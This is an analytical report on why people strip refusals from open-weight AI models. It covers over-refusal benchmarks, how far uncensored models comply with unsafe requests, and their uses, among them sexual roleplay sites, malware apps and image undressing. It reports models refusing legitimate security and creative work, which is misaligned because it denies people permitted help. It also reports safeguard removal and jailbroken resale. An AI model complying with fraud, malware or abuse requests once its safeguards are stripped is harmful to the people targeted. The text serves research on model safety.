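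In July 2026 Hugging Face found that AI agents had broken into its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says its staff tried to use commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which included real attack commands. Fortune (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The staff then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, on the company's own machines. This also kept the attackers' data, including passwords and keys, inside the company.

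The staff switched models because of refusals, but they did not need one with its safeguards removed. Nothing in their account suggests that GLM-5.2, the model they switched to, had been modified. Hugging Face advised other companies to keep a capable model of their own ready for emergencies, and added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The company has a commercial interest in open models, but its staff clearly lost time because of the refusals.

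A larger study suggests that people doing less dramatic security work run into the same problem. Each year, American students defend computer systems against professional attackers at the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) examined 2,390 requests that students had written for AI models during the competition. The models refused 12.2% of them, counting vague answers that avoided the question as refusals. When students explained that they had permission, the models refused more often (21.8%), perhaps because people who want to trick a model often make the same claim.

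Campbell and colleagues did not report what the students did after a refusal. A student who was refused after telling the truth might well look for a model that answers without an explanation, but an ordinary model could have avoided many of the refusals. Meta's Llama 3.3, an open-weight model with its safety training in place, refused 6.6% of requests, compared with 19.5% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All three models in the study date from 2024, so the rates may be different now.

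Complaints have continued with newer models. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, argues that each refusal slows defenders down, while attackers can choose a model that won't refuse them. OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers* describes similar trouble for defenders and for researchers who look for weaknesses by attacking systems. AI companies have set up programmes for vetted users, which should help the professionals who get in. An independent researcher without an employer to vouch for them may have more reason to use an uncensored model.

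There is much less evidence on medicine and policing. One member of r/LocalLLaMA used a model to help therapy patients talk through their problems, and another found it easier to run a local model than to arrange the contract that American health privacy law requires. Both wanted to protect private data, and neither complained of refusals. Samuel Hunter's example of police simulating attacks is a possible use, not an officer's account of having tried it. Nobody seems to have studied whether doctors or police officers turn to modified models because others refuse their requests.

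### Users missing from the evidence

Most people who download a model never write about it. The r/LocalLLaMA sample included 5,647 people, at least half of whom had written only one comment in it, while the uncensored models on Hugging Face have tens of millions of downloads. People who post are probably more enthusiastic and more technically skilled than those who don't. Reddit's users are also younger and more often male than the general population, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, and almost nothing is known about the members of this forum. Someone who downloaded a model to get one answer, and never posted, may have had a reason that nobody on the forum would mention.

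People with criminal aims are unlikely to explain them on a public forum, but some do so elsewhere. NPR describes a user of a cybercrime forum who asked how to get around a model's guardrails to make scam calls, and another who recommended Weidmann's tool. In a chat room for supporters of the Islamic State, someone claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research how much explosive would destroy Trump Tower, though this may have been a boast. Organisations that monitor crime and extremism found these examples, so the cases show that such users exist but not how many there are.

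Nearly all this evidence is in English. Liu and colleagues translated threads in other languages, but r/LocalLLaMA is an English-language forum, and both studies of Character.AI used characters written in English. Users elsewhere may have different reasons. Someone in China might care more about political refusals than someone in Texas, and a Finnish speaker might care most about whether the model writes good Finnish, as one member of r/LocalLLaMA did. Around half of new uncensored models are based on Chinese models, so Chinese-language forums would be an obvious place to look next.

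## Experiments that test the reasons given

Makers and users often complain of over-refusal (refusals of harmless requests), and some users believe that safety training makes a model less capable. Researchers have tested both claims. They have also tested whether models called "uncensored" are in fact uncensored, and whether a model can end up with weak refusals by accident.

### How researchers measure over-refusal

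To measure over-refusal, researchers need requests that are harmless but look dangerous. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, wrote 250 such questions by hand. Some use a violent word in a harmless sense, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a running program. The researchers then changed as few words as possible to produce a harmful counterpart, in this case about killing a person. A good model answers the first question and refuses the second, while a model that reacts to the word "kill" may refuse both.

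The researchers sorted the answers by hand into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal. In one partial refusal, the model warned that killing time at an airport was unsafe, then suggested ways to do it. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partially refused another 21.6%. It would not explain how to kill someone in the video game *Call of Duty*, for example. Many of the refusals came from standing instructions that Meta supplied with the model. Meta withdrew these instructions after criticism, and without them full refusals fell to 14%. A model from Mistral fully refused only 0.8% of the harmless questions, but it also answered some of the most unsafe questions.

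Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automated the work in *OR-Bench*. They had a language model write harmful requests and turn them into harmless ones that still looked suspicious, then had three other models vote on whether each was harmless. This gave them 80,000 requests, including a hard set of about 1,000 that several leading models had refused. They estimate that up to about 2% of the accepted requests are actually harmful.

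For *FalseReject*, a more recent test, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) kept a request only if at least one model refused it, and human annotators checked that a model could answer it safely.

Researchers choose these requests for their difficulty, so a model that refuses half of them may refuse almost nothing in ordinary use. Cui and colleagues note that a random sample of everyday requests produces very few refusals. People whose work involves requests that resemble harmful ones will get more refusals, as the students in the cyber defence competition did.

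Results also depend on how researchers recognise a refusal. Cui and colleagues searched the answers to their full set of prompts for typical refusal phrases, which takes little computing power but can mislead. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 32.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini using this method, but 20.9% when models judged the whole answer. GPT-5 mini often opened with a refusal and then answered anyway.

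### Whether over-refusal is falling

Over-refusal has fallen considerably on the older tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* found that recent closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google refused at most 2.8% of XSTest's harmless questions. The same models refused between 15.2% and 45.2% of the requests in FalseReject, so they still over-refuse.

Open-weight models vary more. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 of them, none newer than about early 2025, and found that they refused between 0.26% and 40.7% of harmless OR-Bench requests. *STAR-S* (2026), a paper on a safety training method, gives a result for one of DeepSeek's smaller reasoning models. The latest figures are in *K2-Horizon* (2026), where researchers at a university in Abu Dhabi describe and test their own family of open models.

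| Open-weight model | Test | Harmless requests refused | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, without Meta's instructions | XSTest | 14% | Röttger and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B | XSTest | 10.4% | *STAR-S* |
| Llama 3 8B | OR-Bench | 11.1% | Al Hasan and Biswas |
| Qwen2.5 7B | OR-Bench | 0.8% | Al Hasan and Biswas |
| Llama 3.1 405B | FalseReject | 25.4% | Zhang and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1 | FalseReject | 0.3% | Zhang and colleagues |
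| K2-Horizon 375B | FalseReject | 49.5% | *K2-Horizon* |
| K2-Horizon 375B | OR-Bench, hard set | 52.5% | *K2-Horizon* |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The figures from Zhang and colleagues count only outright refusals. Counting partial answers as refusals raises Llama 3.1's figure to 43.7% and DeepSeek-R1's to 12.5%. The K2-Horizon researchers may have used yet another definition of refusal.

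K2-Horizon refuses about half of the hard requests, but it improves on its predecessor, K2-V2. It averaged 80.0% on ten tests of over-refusal, up from 63.7% for K2-V2. It also refused 12% of leading questions about politics and public figures in the United Arab Emirates, compared with 29.5% for K2-V2. Model size made little difference, and the researchers attributed the remaining refusals to how they trained the model.

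Progress in reducing mistaken refusals has been uneven across developers. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) tested 16 open-weight models by asking them to answer as people from various social groups. Mistaken refusals fell almost to zero in later Llama models and dropped sharply in Qwen, but rose in Google's Gemma 2. But on a test about demographic groups, Al Hasan and Biswas found a small rise from 6.6% in Llama 2 to 8.6% in Llama 3.1.

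Models seem to refuse least when carrying out practical tasks. The K2-Horizon researchers gave four open-weight models 57 harmless tasks that involved browsing, coding or handling files. GLM-5.2 refused one, and K2-Horizon, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash refused none.

Over-refusal is therefore falling, but it remains common for requests that look dangerous. Novelists and security testers can still truthfully complain that models refuse legitimate work, while people who use a recent open-weight model to sort files or write code have much less reason to complain.

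### Whether over-refusal justifies removing every refusal

Some of the mistaken refusals support what Hartford and Weidmann said about speech. When Al Hasan and Biswas asked Llama 3 8B for help with a website for debate and free speech, it replied that it could not create a site with "debatable content". The same model declined to respond to a prompt expressing pride in being Jewish, in case its answer seemed discriminatory.

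Makers would have a better case for removing all refusals if models couldn't refuse harmful requests without also refusing some harmless ones. The evidence on this is mixed. Cui and colleagues found that, among 32 models, those that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often (a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect match). Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no relationship among their 21 models.

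The two studies disagree partly because they counted different things. Cui and colleagues counted refusals of harmful requests, whereas Al Hasan and Biswas counted harmful answers. A model that responds to a harmful request with safe advice instead of refusing scores well only on the second measure. The studies also tested different models.

Results for individual models are more informative than either correlation. Qwen2.5 7B refused 0.8% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench and gave harmful answers to only 0.16% of the toxic ones. At least on that test, a model could avoid most mistaken refusals and still be safe.

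Further training can also reduce over-refusal. Zhang and colleagues trained two versions of Llama 3 8B on a general collection of examples, adding 1,300 examples of careful answers to suspicious-looking requests for one of them. That version gave useful answers to 99% of FalseReject requests, compared with 57% for the other, and did at least as well on all four safety tests. Some users might still be unhappy, because an answer could count as useful even if it left out part of what they asked for.

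Making a model answer more harmless requests may also make it easier to jailbreak. K2-Horizon answers more harmless requests than K2-V2, but it scored 91.8% for resisting jailbreaks, compared with 96.7% for K2-V2. The developers changed many other things between the two versions, so the lower score may have another cause.

A maker who objected only to mistaken refusals could therefore have started from a model that makes few of them, or trained one to make fewer, although removing every refusal is still more convenient.

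Some frustration with refusals also comes from separate filters, which open-weight models don't have when people run them at home. On OR-Bench's hard set, a filter blocked 17.4% of requests to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and the model refused another 6.2%, according to *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*. Like Hugging Face's staff after the break-in, a customer blocked by such a filter may need only an unmodified open-weight model.

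The counts of uncensored models suggested that producers choose base models more for their popularity than for their strictness, and OR-Bench supports this. On OR-Bench, Llama 3 8B refused harmless requests about 14 times as often as Qwen2.5 7B, yet producers increasingly chose Qwen in 2025.

However, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found that unmodified Qwen models refused unsafe requests more often than Llama did. A producer who objects to any refusals would have good reason to modify these models. OR-Bench was also not designed to detect political censorship, so this is only weak evidence about what producers want.

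Someone uncensored a DeepSeek model even though it already complied with many unsafe requests. But what appears to be the same model refused 10.4% of XSTest's harmless questions, so the person who modified it may have had a legitimate complaint.

### Whether removing safeguards makes a model more capable

Some members of r/LocalLLaMA believed that filtering damages a model's reasoning. An uncensored model could seem more capable because it attempts tasks that the original refuses, such as writing a torture scene, even if it has no more skill. To separate ability from willingness, researchers have to compare the two models on tasks that neither refuses.

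Sokhansanj writes that modified models perform about as well as unmodified ones on harmless tasks. He bases this on earlier studies, in which removing safeguards did not substantially lower scores on general tests. His own experiment used only unsafe requests, so it could not confirm the claim.

It did find some signs of damage. The modified models returned nothing for 0.6% of requests and nonsense, such as endlessly repeated words, for another 2.6%. The unmodified models did neither. Compression may have caused some of these failures, since several of the modified models were compressed copies.

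Researchers can also test whether adding safety training makes a model worse. Zhang and colleagues trained five small models on each of two general collections of examples, with and without safety examples, and tested them on general knowledge and school mathematics. In the 20 resulting comparisons, the model with safety examples scored higher in 11 and lower in 9. No score fell by more than 2.2 points or rose by more than about 4. If safety training damaged reasoning, the scores should have fallen more consistently.

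*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) supports the same conclusion. The researchers varied the refusals in a model's training data, for instance by keeping only the explanation of why a request is unsafe. The changes made almost no difference to the model's scores on tests of factual knowledge, common sense and arithmetic. If refusals barely reduce a model's abilities, removing refusals can do little to improve them.

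These results do not rule out every version of the claim. Zhang and colleagues trained models with no more than 8 billion parameters, and developers may train larger ones far more heavily to refuse. Most of the test questions also had a right answer. The forum member thought that a model needs sexual language to understand people, and a mathematics test cannot measure that kind of understanding.

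Present evidence suggests that removing a model's safeguards leaves its ability roughly the same and may make it slightly less reliable. So users who choose an uncensored model because they think it is more intelligent are probably mistaken.

### Whether uncensored models do what their label says

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* reports the most detailed test of modified models, which complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests on average, against 19.2% for unmodified models. Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models and 5 unmodified ones, using 50 requests on subjects including fraud, election disinformation and stereotypes. Nearly all the requests were direct, with no attempt to trick the model. OpenAI's GPT-5 judged the answers, and partial compliance counted as compliance.

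10a Labs cites a lower figure of 74.1% for the modified models, taken from the preprint of *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, which gives 18.8% for the unmodified ones. Sokhansanj used a weaker model as the judge for the preprint. He later labelled 300 answers himself and compared several judges' decisions with his own. In 99.7% of cases, GPT-5 agreed with him on whether a model had complied. The earlier judge agreed in 89.0%, so the published figure is probably more accurate.

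The comparison included only five unmodified models, and one of them was the permissive DeepSeek model. The other four complied with about 14% of requests, so the difference between the two groups may be larger than it looks. Sokhansanj also favoured large, recent models when he chose the 20, and the thousands of older and smaller ones may behave differently.

Still, the difference is much too large for these problems to explain. The label usually means what people expect, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will answer everything. On average, the modified models failed to comply with one unsafe request in five, and those based on Llama were among the least compliant. Larger models were not consistently more compliant than smaller ones.

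Unmodified models almost never complied with requests for harmful instructions, such as scripts for stealing passwords, while modified models complied more than three-quarters of the time. Compliance rose least for requests that involved bias or stereotypes. Hartford had complained that models reflected a liberal outlook, and a producer who shared his complaint might have wanted to remove those refusals first.

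Sokhansanj suggests that producers may not prioritize biased answers. Another possibility is that a producer can remove a model's refusals without changing what it tends to say about women or immigrants. Each result is also based on only a few requests, because the 50 requests were spread over several categories.

The results on Chinese censorship are mixed. Even unmodified models from Chinese developers often answered requests that touched on China's rules on social stability and faked images, though less often than Western models did. In most of the other categories based on Chinese rules, unmodified models complied with almost no requests. But some of those categories covered matters such as commercial fraud, which a model from any country might refuse to help with. The test is therefore weak evidence of how much political censorship producers had to remove.

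### Weak refusals that nobody intended

Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. Later work shows how strongly ordinary training data can affect a model's safety, although it doesn't measure how often refusals are lost by accident.

The clearest figures come from the same experiments by Zhang and colleagues, who took five models that had not yet had safety training and trained each on 12,000 worked examples of reasoning. The resulting models safely handled between 17% and 67% of the harmful requests in one test. Llama 3 8B did worst, complying fully with about 83%, although nobody had tried to make it permissive. Sokhansanj found a similar rate for deliberately uncensored models, using different requests.

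When the researchers trained the same five models on a different general collection, which may have included some refusals, the models handled at least 99% of those requests safely. After the researchers added 1,300 safety examples to the reasoning data, every model scored at least 97%. A developer who leaves out such examples, perhaps because they seem irrelevant to mathematics, could easily publish a model that refuses very little.

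These models had no safety training to remove. A finished chat model already refuses some requests, and it may keep many of those refusals after fine-tuning. The two kinds of published model can still look the same to an outsider.

DeepSeek's smaller reasoning models are a likely example from outside the laboratory. The company made the one in Sokhansanj's test by training a Qwen model on answers from its larger model, R1. The resulting model complied with more than twice as many unsafe requests as any other unmodified model he tested. On OR-Bench, Al Hasan and Biswas found that a 7-billion-parameter model from the same DeepSeek series gave harmful answers to 29.7% of toxic requests, compared with 0.16% for a Qwen model of the same size.

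DeepSeek presumably wanted small models that could reason, and nothing in either study suggests that it meant to weaken their refusals. It may have started from a version of Qwen without safety training, in which case the problem is again that safety training was never added.

None of these researchers tested a random sample of the derivatives on Hugging Face, so it is unclear how common accidental weakening is. Models found by searching for words like "uncensored" make up less than 1% of the site, and many more people fine-tune models for other purposes. If even a few per cent of those people weakened their models' refusals by accident, they might outnumber the people who did it on purpose.

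A high rate of harmful answers is therefore poor evidence of what a model's maker wanted. The label, the description and the maker's other models are better evidence. Comparing the derivative with its parent also helps. If the two differ only in how often they refuse, the change was unlikely to be an accident.

Some cases will remain unclear even then. A person might fine-tune a model to write fiction, notice that it now rarely refuses requests, and publish it without trying to restore the refusals. They didn't set out to remove the safeguards, but they may have been glad that it happened.

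## What the modified models are used for

Nobody can watch people use a model on their own computers, but some uses leave public traces. Programmers publish applications built on uncensored models, companies sell access to them, and criminals discuss them on forums. People who modify image generators often name the modified model after the person it is meant to depict. These traces are better evidence of what some people want from modified models than of why anyone made them.

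### Applications on GitHub

To find applications, 10a Labs searched GitHub for the names of uncensored models, words describing likely applications and topic tags. It found 44,705 projects, sorted them automatically and kept 1,643 applications that used an uncensored model, recommended one or had one as the default. Nobody checked the sorting or the company's count of models.

General chatbots made up 37% of the applications. Cybersecurity tools and document processing made up 16% each. Another 92 applications, just under 6%, were for sexual roleplay or stories, and nine were dedicated malware generators. The rest included coding tools and specialised programs.

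The company also sorted the applications by apparent intent. It classed 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning their developers designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or "content that specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails". It called the other 1,232 ambiguous because they could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes.

The last part of that definition is broad enough to include a program that writes legal erotica. The malicious group must also contain more than hacking tools. Even if every cybersecurity tool and malware generator were malicious, they would account for only 266 of the 411 applications, assuming each belongs to one group. 10a Labs does not explain what makes the other 145 malicious.

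The number of applications is also a poor measure of how much they are used. The 1,643 applications have about 11,600 stars in total, an average of seven each, and 109 of them have more than a third of the stars. Applications for sexual roleplay and stories average 3.7. One developer published a hacking assistant that has 201 stars and a malware generator that has 25. Many of these projects have probably had few users besides their developers.

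### Whether "ambiguous" applications show anything about intent

10a Labs reports no category for harmless applications, so the best result a program could get was "ambiguous". Almost any general tool could help someone do something harmful, so that label would fit most chatbots, including those with their safety training intact. The 75% figure therefore doesn't show whether most developers have good or bad intentions. Taken strictly, the results are compatible with any malicious share from 25% to 100%, and even the 25% depends on an unchecked classifier.

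10a Labs concludes that removing safety constraints was "a deliberate design choice" in the ambiguous group, but its own data suggest another explanation for many of these applications. About 30% of all the applications use a single family of models made by Eric Hartford. 10a Labs attributes this mainly to Ollama, a program for running models at home, which offers Hartford's models by default and lets a developer add one with a single command. Ollama appears in the instructions for 43% of the applications, compared with 14% for direct downloads from Hugging Face. A developer looking for a capable free model could easily have picked one of Hartford's without caring about refusals.

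Developers of document-processing tools probably gain little from using an uncensored model, because ordinary models rarely refuse to summarise a contract or search a folder of PDFs. Many general chatbots built on modified models, however, advertise their lack of restrictions. This is good evidence that some people want a chatbot that doesn't refuse, but not of what those people want to ask it.

Cybersecurity tools are ambiguous for another reason. A security tester and an attacker may run the same program. The tester has the target owner's permission, but the code doesn't show this, and the seller may not know it either. SC Media reports that Abliteration.ai, which markets its models for simulated attacks, has not yet introduced robust identity checks.

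An earlier search of GitHub found a much lower share of malicious uses. Lin and colleagues searched for the names of uncensored models, and two security professionals spent seven days reading the 1,045 results. They found 229 applications that used such models, most of them harmless programs for a user's own computer. They judged only 14 (6%) to be malicious, all of them for sexual roleplay or stories.

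Differences in how the two groups searched may explain part of the gap. 10a Labs searched later, and it also looked for particular kinds of application and went through particular developers' work, which could have turned up more hacking tools. Lin and colleagues had people read the projects, which makes their sorting more trustworthy, but they counted all sexual roleplay as malicious. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of how many developers mean harm.

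### Websites that sell access

Sexual content is far more prominent on websites. Lin and colleagues collected 853 sites from seven directories of AI services and narrowed them to 188 that seemed to offer uncensored text. They then tried to identify the models behind each site by checking its settings pages, reading users' discussions and inspecting the data it exchanged with a browser. This worked for 65 sites, 52 of which used at least one uncensored model. (The paper gives two different totals for the models behind the sites, 543 and 636, but arrives at 52 sites both times.)

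Thirty-seven of the 52 offered sexual roleplay, 15 offered uncensored chat, and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. Eight offered sexual stories, and seven of those also offered roleplay. The table compares these results with those from the two GitHub searches and with the purposes that makers advertise in their models' descriptions and tags, which Lin and colleagues also studied.

| Where researchers looked | Number examined | Sexual roleplay or stories | Hacking and security |
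|---|---|---|---|
| Model descriptions (Lin and colleagues) | 11,598 models | 3,446 for roleplay alone (30%) | 413 (4%) |
| Websites (Lin and colleagues) | 52 sites | 38 (73%) | 10 (19%) |
| GitHub (Lin and colleagues) | 229 applications | 14 (6%) | None judged malicious |
| GitHub (10a Labs) | 1,643 applications | 92 (6%) | 266 (16%) |

The 73% figure is partly a result of how the search was done, because two of the seven directories list only sexual chatbots. A real difference between websites and GitHub is also plausible, since people who want an erotic chatbot will pay for one that works in a browser, while code published on GitHub reflects the interests of programmers.

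Lin and colleagues describe 43 of the 52 sites as malicious and treat sexual roleplay as a form of cybercrime. Most people would not call an adult's erotic conversation with a chatbot a crime. Excluding the sites that offered only sexual roleplay or stories leaves 10 of the 43. More seriously, 29 of the 37 roleplay sites had characters that people could use in fantasies about child sexual abuse, although Lin and colleagues don't explain how they judged this.

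One of these sites, Muah.AI, had over 14,000 active users and charged between $19.99 and $99.99 a month for membership. The researchers found 183 accounts whose owners said they had paid, though there may have been more paying members. The site had renamed two of Hartford's models, apparently to hide where they came from. It began removing characters made for child sexual abuse roleplay after reports that it hosted them. Some users then wrote new ones that evaded its rules by describing an adult playing a child.

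Of the 52 sites, 37 offered ordinary or closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, alongside models that don't refuse requests.

### Criminal forums

Evidence from criminal forums shows purpose more clearly, but there is much less of it. Lin and colleagues searched three underground forums for the names of uncensored models, narrowed 16,106 listings by keyword, and read those that remained. They found 32 relevant listings, which mentioned 61 models. Twenty of the listings promoted applications for purposes including erotic roleplay, malicious code and hacking. In the other 12, experienced users explained how to build such an application at home instead of buying one.

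The forum posts show that some criminals know about these models and recommend them to one another, but not how many people followed the advice or whether anyone used the models to commit a crime. Advertisements are also unreliable evidence of what a product can do.

Criminals don't always need to remove a model's safeguards, because some models come without them. Sellers of WormGPT, a chatbot for hackers, claimed that it ran on GPT-J, which never had any safety training. Another program that Lin and colleagues found, built to imitate Adolf Hitler, used a small model that also had no safeguards. Its maker trained the model further on Hitler's speeches, books and letters, and it answered 94% of 192 racist and hateful prompts.

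Some supposedly uncensored services don't use open weights. Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* describes a subscription chatbot sold openly to cybercriminals in August 2026 with the promise of "no filters, no guardrails". Security researchers found that it was reselling jailbroken access to Grok, a closed commercial model. A criminal who advertises or asks for "uncensored AI" may mean a jailbroken chatbot, so researchers should check before counting such cases as use of modified open-weight models.

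### Extremists and fraudsters

The best-known extremist case is WYSU's story of the Islamic State supporter who claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI. Counter Extremism Project's *The risks of "uncensored" AI in the hands of terrorists* (2026) says only that the user "allegedly" questioned such a system, and neither account identifies the model. The fraud case is also incomplete, since nothing in the story shows that the forum user who wanted to make scam calls followed the advice to try Weidmann's tool, or called anyone. Both cases are anecdotes that show interest in modified models more than use of them.

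The most systematic search for later cases, by the British non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups had used the modified models, apart from one extremist chatbot. The organisation also tested more than 130 models on hundreds of requests that someone planning an attack might make. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that every abliterated model failed. One of Meta's models scored 97 out of 100 before abliteration and about 3 afterwards. The organisation acknowledges that its test measures whether a model provides what someone asks for, not whether that person could act on it.

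In September 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 29,000 repositories advertised as uncensored or without safeguards, according to CBS News, so a shortage of such models doesn't explain the lack of cases. If these models strongly appealed to terrorists, evidence of wider use might have emerged by now, though people planning an attack have good reason to hide it.

Tech Against Terrorism (2026) had announced in July that its incident tracker contained more than 30 public cases of terrorist and violent extremist use of AI. These cases need not involve modified models, so they don't necessarily contradict the later finding. WYSU notes that people have used popular chatbots with guardrails to plan mass violence, and some of the extremists in the tracker may have used such chatbots too.

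### Image generators and real people

The name of a modified image generator often shows its purpose. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) examined Civitai, a site where people share modified image models. It found 34,439 variants that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", almost all made to produce realistic pictures of identifiable people. Users had downloaded them 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022. Most were adapters, which someone can train in about 15 minutes from as few as 20 photographs.

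The researchers also hand-labelled 15,349 variants of two popular image generators, Stable Diffusion and Flux, leaving out those with few downloads. About 2,080 depicted identifiable people, 96% of them women. These made up 7% of the Stable Diffusion variants and 29% of the Flux variants, so making images of real people is one of the main reasons for modifying Flux, at least among frequently downloaded variants.

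It is harder to tell how many makers wanted sexual images. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the celebrity variants "sexy" and only 77 "nude", but they had good reason to avoid these tags because Civitai forbids suggestive pictures of real people. Of the 100 most popular variants, 14 depicted pornography performers. Hawkins and colleagues did not generate any images, for ethical reasons. Some downloaders may have wanted only a portrait of a favourite singer. The women depicted may object even to portraits, and the researchers found no mention of consent in the descriptions they examined on Hugging Face.

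Unlike people who remove a text model's refusals, the makers of these variants leave the original's safeguards alone and add the likeness of a particular woman. Stable Diffusion's built-in safeguard is a separate program that checks the finished picture for explicit content, and someone who runs the model at home can leave it out. The model itself does not learn to decline requests as a chatbot does. An adapter trained on one actress is also made for a single purpose, generating pictures of her, whereas an uncensored text model has thousands of possible uses. Anyone who makes such an adapter either wants those pictures or expects that others will.

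Money does not seem to explain much of this work. The celebrity variants had together earned about 1,500 dollars in tips on Civitai, or roughly four cents per variant, although some makers may have been paid elsewhere. Half of the 2,804 uploaders had published only one variant, while one had published 975. Uncensored text models follow a similar pattern, with a few people publishing constantly and most publishing only once.

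### What people ask image editors to do

The research organisation AI Forensics tested demand more directly. It put its own image-editing demos on Hugging Face, recorded what people asked for, and returned an error message instead of a picture (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026, *Unmoderated by Design*). In one week the demos received 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. A language model classified the requests, and the researchers checked some of the classifications by hand.

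It classed 73% of the requests as sexual. Of those, 83% (about 60% of all requests) asked the tool to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in an uploaded picture. Nearly all the people in those pictures were women. In 6.7% of the sexual requests, or roughly 50 in a single week, the target was a minor.

Bouchaud and Semenzin regard 73% as a minimum because they hadn't advertised the demos as sexual. It could also be too high as an estimate of what people want from image editors in general. Many mainstream tools can remove a background, but people whose sexual requests those tools refuse have to look elsewhere. Nobody received a picture, so some people probably tried again in different words. The researchers did not record who sent each request, to protect users' privacy, so they can't tell how many people were involved. They also could not tell how many of the pictures showed real people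 rather than AI-generated ones.

Only 3.6% of the requests involved a recognisable person. Training an adapter takes a set of photographs, which are easy to find for a celebrity. But an editing tool needs only one photograph, which could show a classmate or colleague. Counts of celebrity variants therefore probably miss most of the people users want to undress.

People who want these images may have little need for a modified model. The researchers plainly asked nine of the models behind popular editing demos to undress a person in an AI-generated picture, and seven complied. People won't bother to remove refusals that a model doesn't have, so demand for these images is not a measure of demand for safeguard removal.

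### How far use reveals a maker's motive

Hartford's models have been used for such different purposes that inferring his motive from any one of them could be misleading. People have built document tools and general chatbots on them. Muah.AI used two of them for erotic roleplay, and the developer of the hacking assistant and malware generator used another. Hartford had defended erotic roleplay and rejected responsibility for what users do, which suggests that he accepted the risk of misuse but doesn't show that he wanted it.

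The harmful purpose may also come from someone other than the person who modified the model. According to 10a Labs, the hacking and malware applications are conventional programs built on models that other people had published. Their developers made them malicious by adding instructions, tools and an interface, without changing the models any further.

Lin and colleagues found that 25 of the 52 websites used an uncensored model commercially although its licence forbade this. Some of the models' makers may only have copied the licence from the model they modified, but others presumably did not want companies to sell their work.

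How a model is used is better evidence of why it was made when the maker and the user are the same. Two of the sites, one for hacking and one for erotic stories and roleplay, ran models that their own developers had made for the purpose. The maker's description of a model can also be evidence of motive. In about 85% of cases where the 52 sites offered sexual or hacking services, they had chosen a model whose description matched the service. A maker who describes a model as suitable for erotic roleplay very probably expected people to use it for that, and may have made it for them. This reasoning does not apply when the maker mentions only uncensored content in general, which is the most common purpose in the descriptions and tags and appears for 5,056 models.

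### Private use and the scale of harm

Most use of downloaded models leaves no public trace, whether a novelist is writing a murder scene or a man is making sexual images of a colleague and keeping them private. Hawkins and colleagues think the worst material circulates in private, so their count of public variants misses it. Nobody knows whether the share of harmful use is higher or lower than the visible cases suggest.

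Investigators can see much more of what people do with closed models than with modified open-weight ones. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic revealed that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Anthropic could find and ban the accounts because it runs the model. A list of known incidents will therefore underrepresent modified models.

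Even if only a small share of users mean harm, they could still do a lot of it. Suppose that 100,000 people use uncensored models and 1% are fraudsters who each send convincing messages to 1,000 people. Together they would reach a million targets. Similarly, one person using an image model with a single adapter can make any number of pictures of the same woman.

A regulator could therefore have good reason to worry about modified models even if most users only wanted stories. But the amount of harm is not evidence of what most users want, let alone what the people who modify the models want. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told CBS News that people should not equate "abliterated" with "harmful", since a refusal can block useful work too. It is also unclear how much of the harm depends on removing safeguards. A fraudster without an uncensored model might give up or pay for a jailbroken chatbot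 instead.

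## A classification of motives, compared with software forks

No published study appears to have surveyed the people who remove models' safeguards or sorted their reasons into the categories researchers use for software forks. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) comes nearest, examining motivations in 14 projects that build open language models. It covers organisations such as Meta and Hugging Face, whose reasons for training and releasing models may have little in common with a hobbyist's reasons for removing refusals. A classification of motives for removing safeguards must therefore rely on indirect evidence, such as statements by the makers of modified models and what people build with those models.

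### Eight motives

The categories below classify people's motives, so one person can fall into several. Asking what else would have satisfied the person makes similar motives easier to tell apart.

- People who want a model for a blocked task have legitimate work that it refuses by mistake. A model that made fewer mistakes would satisfy them.
- People who want control over their own system object to anyone else deciding what a model on their computer may do. A more lenient model would not satisfy them, because its developer would still be deciding.
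- People who want creative or sexual content ask for fiction that a developer may refuse on purpose. A model designed for adults would do.
- People who do research or security testing need harmful output in order to study it or defend against it. Some would be content with a developer's programme for vetted users.
- People with a political or cultural disagreement dislike particular values that a developer has trained into a model. They would prefer a model with other values, which might refuse just as often.
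- People who want income hope that customers, clients or donors will pay them. They would presumably switch to other work that paid better.
- People moved by curiosity and standing enjoy the technical problem or the recognition. Any hard problem with an appreciative audience might do.
- People who intend harm want to defraud, abuse or injure someone. A jailbroken closed model might serve them equally well.

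Curiosity and standing are separate motives, but outsiders can rarely tell them apart because makers who enjoy the work publish in much the same way as makers who want admirers. Intent to harm covers only people who want the harm, not makers who merely accept the risk of misuse. The list omits incidental safety loss because nobody had a motive for it.

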